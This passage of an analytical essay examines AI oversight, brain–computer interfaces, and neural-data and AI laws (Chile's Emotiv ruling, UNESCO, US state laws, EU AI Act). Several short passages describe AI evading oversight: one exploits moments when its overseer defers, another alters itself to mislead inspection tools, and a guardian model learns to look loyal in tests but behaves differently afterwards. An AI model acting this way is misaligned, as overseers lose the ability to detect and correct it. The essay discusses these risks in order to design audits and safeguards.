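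They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other as parts of one system. At their boldest, they write that constraining an external system cannot achieve safety. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that limiting an AI's abilities or specifying its goals is not enough alone. Their practical proposals include the following:

- People should keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and makes calculations.
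- The AI should justify its answers, signal uncertainty, draw on varied sources and show where its information came from.
- It should let users compare sources and see what it is focusing on, and prompt them to verify its answers when the stakes are high.
- Researchers could measure how tightly a person and an AI are coupled by how much their decisions reveal about each other, or by how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions.

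Most of this is sensible advice for designing an assistant, but Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated the framework. Justifications can also backfire. The tutors were more likely to make the same mistakes as an AI when it gave reasons.

The bold claim is much harder to defend. A supplier that profits from convenience may not add prompts to verify unless a customer or regulator insists, and that would be an external constraint. A person also cannot regulate an agent that works while she sleeps, or a model that another company runs for its own purposes. Someone outside the pair needs the power to stop those systems.

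### Can people check an AI that supplies part of their judgement?

An overseer who relies on an AI to form her opinion of its work may repeat its mistakes instead of catching them. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its decisions. She adopts its view without question in a share d of cases, and in the rest she judges for herself and misses a share m of the mistakes. The share of all decisions that contain a mistake she fails to catch is:

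10% × [d + (1 − d) × m]

| Overseer | d | m | Uncaught mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everything without AI | 0 | 0.20 | 2% of decisions |
| Adopts the AI's view half the time | 0.5 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Always adopts the AI's view | 1 | – | 10% |
| Rarely defers, and judges better with AI help | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

Gutoreva and colleagues respond to a related objection, that good design can keep people in a supervisory role. They say AI agents undermine this role by working through many steps and changing how their supervisors think. They may be right, but this strengthens the independence objection. If an AI has changed how its overseer thinks, someone whose thinking it hasn't changed should also check the work.

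The last row of the table suggests a better reply. An overseer who refuses all help may be independent but unable to understand what the AI is doing. niplav suggests that someone connected to an AI through a BCI might follow its reasoning in real time and notice an attempt to hide something. If the AI's help improves the overseer's judgement more than it weakens her independence, she will catch more mistakes.

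This reply works for ordinary mistakes, which don't depend on whether she is paying attention. An AI with harmful aims could act on them in exactly the cases where she defers. niplav also imagines an AI that knows which tools people use to inspect it and alters itself so that the tools display something manipulative. An excellent average score for the pair could conceal both problems.

Estimating d and m requires testing the overseer on cases where someone else knows the right answer. An auditor may use a company's own accounting software, but she also asks the bank for statements. Similarly, an overseer who works closely with an AI needs some evidence and some colleagues that don't depend on it.

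### Growing extra brain tissue

Another proposal is to enlarge the human part of the system. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares connecting people to machines, giving them brain organoids (pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a hybrid of the two. The comparison is a mathematical model rather than an experiment, and it contains no measurements of capacity or risk.

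The model assumes that AI's abilities grow exponentially and that people add only as much capacity as they need to compete. It also assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the user's identity, while a machine adds none of this risk. If a brain has 100 units of capacity and its owner needs 160, she could add 60 units of organoid, or 20 of organoid and 40 of machine. In the model, the hybrid option poses less risk to her identity.

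Machines pose a different problem, which Kitamura calls the risk to authentic consent. The woman's machine might read a 400-page description of an upgrade, summarise it in a sentence and recommend that she accept. If she says yes, she has understood only the sentence. Kitamura assumes that any processing that makes consent valid must happen in the user's own brain. Her brain limits how fast she can exchange information with the machine, so a faster machine can't raise this limit indefinitely. An organoid can, because it counts as part of her brain in the model. Kitamura therefore concludes that machines alone will eventually fall behind AI and that the hybrid offers the best balance.

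These conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One patient said of her seizure-warning implant that "it became me", which shows that a machine can affect someone's sense of identity too. The model also treats the organoid as foreign enough to change who the user is, yet counts its activity as her own when she consents. If the first organoid has changed her, it is unclear whether she can consent to a larger one on behalf of the person who agreed to the first. As AI kept improving, the consent limit would force even hybrid users to keep adding tissue, which would further increase the risk to their identity.

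*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024), one of Kitamura's sources on autonomy, concludes that these devices raise basic questions about conscious selfhood, beyond their practical benefits and risks. Extra brain capacity is easier to justify for someone who has lost part of their brain. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) describes an auxiliary system outside the skull, also still only a proposal, for people such as a surgeon whose stroke damaged his movement and language.

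### Could brain interfaces make a dictatorship permanent?

Brain recordings that help an AI learn what people like could also help a government find out what they dislike. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that BCIs could let a totalitarian regime rule forever. Rafferty (2021) develops the argument in a journal article:

1. BCIs that read the brain would expose dissent that careful people now hide.
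2. BCIs that stimulate the brain would let the state punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them from forming.
3. A regime with both would be safe from revolt, and nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion.
4. Free countries would still occasionally collapse into dictatorship, but none would ever recover.
5. Eventually every country would be a dictatorship.

Suppose each free country has a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing into dictatorship each year. If none recovers, about 37 per cent of them will still be free after 200 years and 8 per cent after 500. If each dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of recovering each year, the share of free countries settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or two thirds. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it settles at about 17 per cent. A small chance of recovery is therefore enough to keep dictatorship from becoming permanent everywhere, though most people might still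 live under it.

The argument assumes that a regime could put a device in nearly everyone, read their attitudes to particular people and ideas, and attach emotions to those ideas. Present technology is far from being able to do this. Stimulators can shift a mood but can't insert a belief, and attempts to decode free thought have produced mostly gibberish.

Rafferty expects future devices to detect dissent "without fail", but even a fairly accurate decoder would make many errors. Suppose a government tests a million people, 1 per cent of them dissidents, with a decoder that is right 81 per cent of the time for dissidents and loyal citizens alike. It would flag about 8,100 dissidents and 188,100 loyal citizens, so only about 4 per cent of the people it flagged would be dissidents. A brutal regime might not care, since fear of the scanner could keep people quiet, but that fear would not make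 dissent impossible.

It would also be hard to implant a whole population by force, because people could resist before their operations. In a more plausible route that Rafferty describes, people buy the devices themselves and a later government takes over the data and controls. Somebody would still have to run the system, and an engineer able to adjust everyone's loyalty would be well placed to overthrow the dictator. The regime could have an AI run the system instead, but the regime would then have to align that AI.

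Rafferty considers several defences, including bans on non-medical BCIs, social stigma, and encouraging companies to make read-only devices that need no surgery. Read-only devices would prevent forced stimulation but not surveillance, and Rafferty concedes that they might increase demand for more invasive ones. Rebels might also disable implants with an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack. Either could free people from a regime's control but could also switch off a stimulator that suppresses a patient's tremor or seizures.

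## Laws on neural data, consent and human oversight

Most laws that mention the brain deal with companies that record its activity, and they protect the wearer's control over those recordings. Fewer rules limit what a device may do to its wearer or require that someone be able to stop the device, and legislators have paid little attention to cases where the wearer is a dictator.

### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

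Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the change, then bought a brain-recording headset and took its maker to court.

According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), the headset arrived at Girardi's home on 21 March 2022. It was an Insight, a wireless headband from the San Francisco company Emotiv with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity. To record anything, he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and install its software, accepting the company's terms at each step. Emotiv stored all the recordings of his brain activity, but he could not export them because he had chosen the free licence.

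Girardi complained that hackers could steal the recordings, that someone could work out whose they were, and that Emotiv could sell or reuse them without his permission. He also objected that the company kept brain data for research after users closed their accounts. He asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so.

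Emotiv replied that he had expressly agreed to its terms, had listed only hypothetical risks, and had never used his right to withdraw consent. It also argued that its research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's privacy law does not cover.

A lower court rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It held that research on people requires their express consent to a stated purpose, and that customers do not give this consent by accepting a device's terms. The point about terms is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other wearers, since many people accept terms without reading them. A company could not avoid the consent requirement just by removing names from the recordings.

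The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told Chile's public health institute and customs service to assess the headset. The court did not order Emotiv to change its privacy policy or stop selling the device, and the deletion order covered only Girardi's data. Even so, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who campaigns for legal protection of the brain, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2023) that the decision was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence".

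The ruling may have limited effect. The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy by selling the Insight headset without all the necessary authorisations and without a health evaluation. But the health institute had already told the court that the headset needed no authorisation from it. In 2024 the institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that this leaves no obvious regulator for such products. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to scores that software calculates from the recordings, such as a rating of the wearer's concentration. A bill with more detailed rules has passed the Senate, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing experts on it in April 2026.

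The ruling gave Girardi back some personal control and reduced Emotiv's power over him. Because the headset only reads brain activity, the court did not have to consider a device that also acts on the brain.

### What UNESCO asks of states

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UNESCO's guide to the text, the agency's 194 member states negotiated it word by word. They agreed that it should cover brain recordings and also data from eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when someone can use that data to infer a person's mental state.

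It recommends that states make it easy to opt out of glasses and earbuds with neural sensors, and that schools not use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children. The latter would count against the attention headbands that some Chinese schools have tried. Under its recommendations, employers should deploy such devices only after consulting staff and deciding jointly with them, and each worker should be free to refuse or withdraw. This goes further than the US state laws against compulsory chips, which don't cover wearables.

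Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* lists further rules that UNESCO asks states to impose on suppliers. States should prohibit companies from using neural data in recommender systems to manipulate people, restrict its use for nudging, and ban marketing to people while they sleep. They should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement. Taking this seriously would mean helping an analyst who feels she must get a brain link because her rival has one, though it is hard to see how a law could remove that kind of pressure.

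On paper, the recommendation protects personal control better than any of the laws do, but it is non-binding guidance (UN News, 2025), so a worker whose employer ignores it can't sue under it. Its influence will depend on whether states copy it into their own laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, drew partly on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI (Inside Privacy). But the United States, home to Neuralink, Meta and Emotiv, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

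### Two state laws and a federal bill

US states have passed binding but narrower rules. In April 2024 Colorado became the first to extend a general privacy law to neural data, as Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* reports. California followed that September. Both states give neural data extra protection as "sensitive" data, but they define neural data differently and place different requirements on companies.

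| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Measurements of the brain or nerves that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people | Measurements of the brain or nerves, but not inferences from other kinds of data |
| Main extra duty | Get the person's consent first | Limit the use of the data if the person asks |
| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 |

Suppose a company sells a sleep headband and uses the wearer's brain activity to decide when to show her mattress advertisements. The recordings are neural data under the California definition quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024). She can see them, have them deleted, and tell the company to stop using them for advertising. But the company may keep using them for advertising until she finds out and acts.

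Colorado would give her a better right, since the company would have to ask her first. But the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) treats neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines to include only data for identification. The company could argue that it identifies her by her email address and uses her brain activity only to tell how tired she is. If a court agreed, the new protection would not apply, though the state's older protection for health data might.

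A muscle-sensing wristband is a borderline case under both laws. They cover the peripheral nervous system, which includes the nerves of the arm, but the band measures voltages in the muscles those nerves control. A supplier and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the laws cover those measurements.

Both laws limit suppliers' power over data, but neither regulates what a device does to the brain. Someone could delete every recording and still be unable to change her implant's settings.

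There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act. It would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and recommend rules to Congress, but it would not give anyone new rights straight away. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears to have stalled there. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

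### Does neural data need its own rules?

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who co-chaired the expert group behind UNESCO's draft, favours separate rules for neural data. People decide what to type or say, but their brains also react in ways they don't choose and may not notice. Anna Wexler, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says neural data reveals little that other data does not. A supplier trying to tell whether someone is anxious may learn more from that person's late-night searches than from a headband.

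Who is right depends partly on the device. For consumer headsets, the evidence favours Wexler, and Farahany has conceded much of the point. In a proposal for regulating AI in brain interfaces, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) write that these headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress, and that muscle movements easily disrupt the recordings. They accept that low-resolution recordings may reveal little more than other data the law already regulates, and that treating all neural data as equally sensitive could hold back research. Implants are different because they can pick up some imagined words, whereas a search history doesn't record sentences that someone decided not to say.

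The two sides could agree on a rule about inferences. An employer who wants to know which workers are losing concentration cares little whether the answer comes from a headband or an eye-tracking camera. UNESCO's recommendation covers both, but California's definition of neural data excludes the camera's data. A rule about inferences also fits Wexler's argument, because it doesn't assume that brain recordings are special.

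Farahany's side still has a good argument that a company can keep today's blurry recordings and analyse them with a better model in ten years. Nobody knows how much such a model could extract, so a right to have raw recordings deleted may be valuable even if they reveal almost nothing now.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates what AI systems do to people as well as what they record. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits an AI system that meets three conditions:

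1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's introduction cites brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as examples of technology that could make such manipulation easier. The ban therefore directly protects personal control against manipulation by suppliers, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

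The third condition makes the ban much narrower. The assistant that steered a shopper towards a €300 vacuum cleaner told her nothing false, though hiding the sponsor might count as deceptive. But she got a better machine for €150 more than she had planned to spend, which is hardly significant harm. An assistant that talked a confused man out of his savings would be a clearer case of such harm. Ordinary EU consumer law might help the shopper more, since it already forbids businesses to hide that they are advertising.

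Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a headband that measures attention only if attention counts as an emotion, which is doubtful.

### Oversight of an implant that acts in milliseconds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

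These duties do not apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, including brain implants, that need an outside safety check under other EU laws. Most earpieces and smart glasses will not count as high-risk.

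Some implants may also fall outside the Act, because it doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, as most of today's adaptive stimulators do. An implant that uses a trained model is a harder case. If one detects the start of a seizure and sends a burst of current 50 milliseconds later, nobody could veto the burst, since a person takes about 250 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on. If the implant sends 300 bursts a day, checking each one afterwards for ten seconds would take 50 minutes a day.

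People can still decide in advance what the implant may do. A doctor could set a maximum current and a maximum number of bursts an hour, and engineers could enforce both with a separate circuit that the model can't change. This would apply a human decision to every burst without delaying it. But it protects only against harms somebody foresaw, and a current well within the limit might still make the patient listless.

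Some of those problems can show up in logs. The implant could record the brain activity before each burst, the current it used and what happened next. If the bursts were independent and averaged 300 a day, the daily count would normally vary by about 17 (√300) either way, so a jump to 400 after a software update would stand out. But seizure activity comes in clusters, so a doctor would need to compare the count with the patient's own history. Oversight also conflicts with privacy, because it requires keeping the same kind of recordings that Girardi went to court to have deleted. The law would therefore have to limit who may see them and for how long.

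A stop control, like the magnet that pauses some epilepsy implants, is the last resort. Switching the implant off completely is not always safe. For a patient with severe tremor, it would be better to turn off the model but keep a steady current that the doctor has already tested. Someone other than the patient may also need to use the stop control, since a person having a seizure can't reach for a magnet.

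Under the Act, organisations that use a system professionally, such as hospitals, appoint its overseers, and Article 14 does not require the overseer to be the patient. Having someone else oversee an implant makes sense when its current might affect the patient's judgement, but a hospital could comply fully while the patient had no way to stop the implant herself. The article protects her safety, but it protects her personal control only if the designers also give her the stop control.

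### A duty of loyalty, and how to check it

Limits and logs are better for catching malfunctions than for catching an implant or assistant that works perfectly but serves its supplier at the user's expense. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany therefore propose that AI in brain interfaces should owe its user a fiduciary duty, like a doctor's duty to a patient or a lawyer's to a client. The law imposes such duties where one person has power over another who can't easily check how that power is used.

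Bhattacharjee and colleagues divide the duty into three parts. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above profit and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means testing the system thoroughly and supporting the user's ability to make her own decisions. Confidentiality means sharing her brain data only for her benefit and with her informed consent. Their model wording would make any business that handles neural data legally responsible for all three.

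They would also build the duty into the software. One model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action, and a separate "guardian" model checks the proposal against the duties and can block it. For example, when a paralysed man uses a robot arm, the decoder might detect his brain preparing to reach before he is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the decoder use this signal to respond faster once he decides, but would not let it move the arm before then.

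Confidentiality is the easiest part to verify. An auditor can monitor which data leave the device, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest proving mathematically that the software can't break a simple rule, such as never exporting raw recordings. Nobody can write a comparable proof that an assistant is loyal, because "the user's best interests" has no exact definition.

An auditor could instead look for disloyalty by running an assistant through 1,000 recorded shopping sessions with a sponsor's contract in its instructions, and another 1,000 without it. If the assistant recommended the sponsor's product in 26 per cent of the first set and 20 per cent of the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. To reliably detect a smaller bias, such as a rise from 20 to 21 per cent, she would need about 25,000 sessions in each set. Yet across a million customers, that one percentage point could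 mean 10,000 extra recommendations. The test also works only if she knows about the contract, so the law would have to give her access to it.

The guardian model also needs checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may learn to look loyal during tests and behave differently afterwards. If the same company trains both models on similar data, the guardian may overlook the actions it should block. The researchers propose outside review boards, testers who try to break the system, and monitoring for gradual changes. They also suggest having separate trusts hold the data, so that a supplier short of money could not simply sell it.

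Loyalty can also become paternalism. A guardian might refuse to let a woman share her brain data with researchers because it classes them as untrustworthy, even though she has thought about it and wants to help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would have it warn her, check that she understands, and then do as she asks. That would protect her personal control, but it wouldn't stop a user who had been talked into a bad decision. I would still give the user the last word, because otherwise the device could overrule her based on its supplier's definition of her interests.

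### What the laws leave out

None of these instruments deals well with an AI agent that is controlled through an implant. The man who can start Grok with an imagined phrase would benefit from a rule requiring an agent to show him the details before it sends, buys or deletes anything. Privacy laws don't address this. Article 14 may apply to the implant that decodes his words, but it is uncertain whether it would cover a separate agent on his computer.

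The laws on neural data also do not increase collective control of AI. The AI Act does provide some, because it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. This power does not depend on how closely people connect to the model.

The clearest gap concerns people whose suppliers stop supporting their implants, as happened to users of the Argus II. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural implants, but the charter is voluntary. Since January 2025, EU law has required makers of medical devices to give six months' notice, where possible, before they stop supplying a product if this could cause serious harm. The notice gives patients time to prepare, but the rule doesn't require anyone to repair an implant or replace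 its battery.

A law could require companies to set aside money for patients' long-term support before the first operation. If support cost $10,000 a year for each patient, ten years of support for the 15 people in NeuroVista's trial would have cost $1.5 million, about 2 per cent of the $70 million the company spent. The true cost would probably be higher, because a few engineers who understand the software cost much the same whether they support 15 people or 350. Such a law might stop some small companies from starting trials, and patients like Rita Leggett would then lose the chance of an implant. A cheaper rule would require suppliers to deposit their software and designs with a third party, who would release them if the company closed. Another firm could then take over the repairs if somebody was willing to pay.
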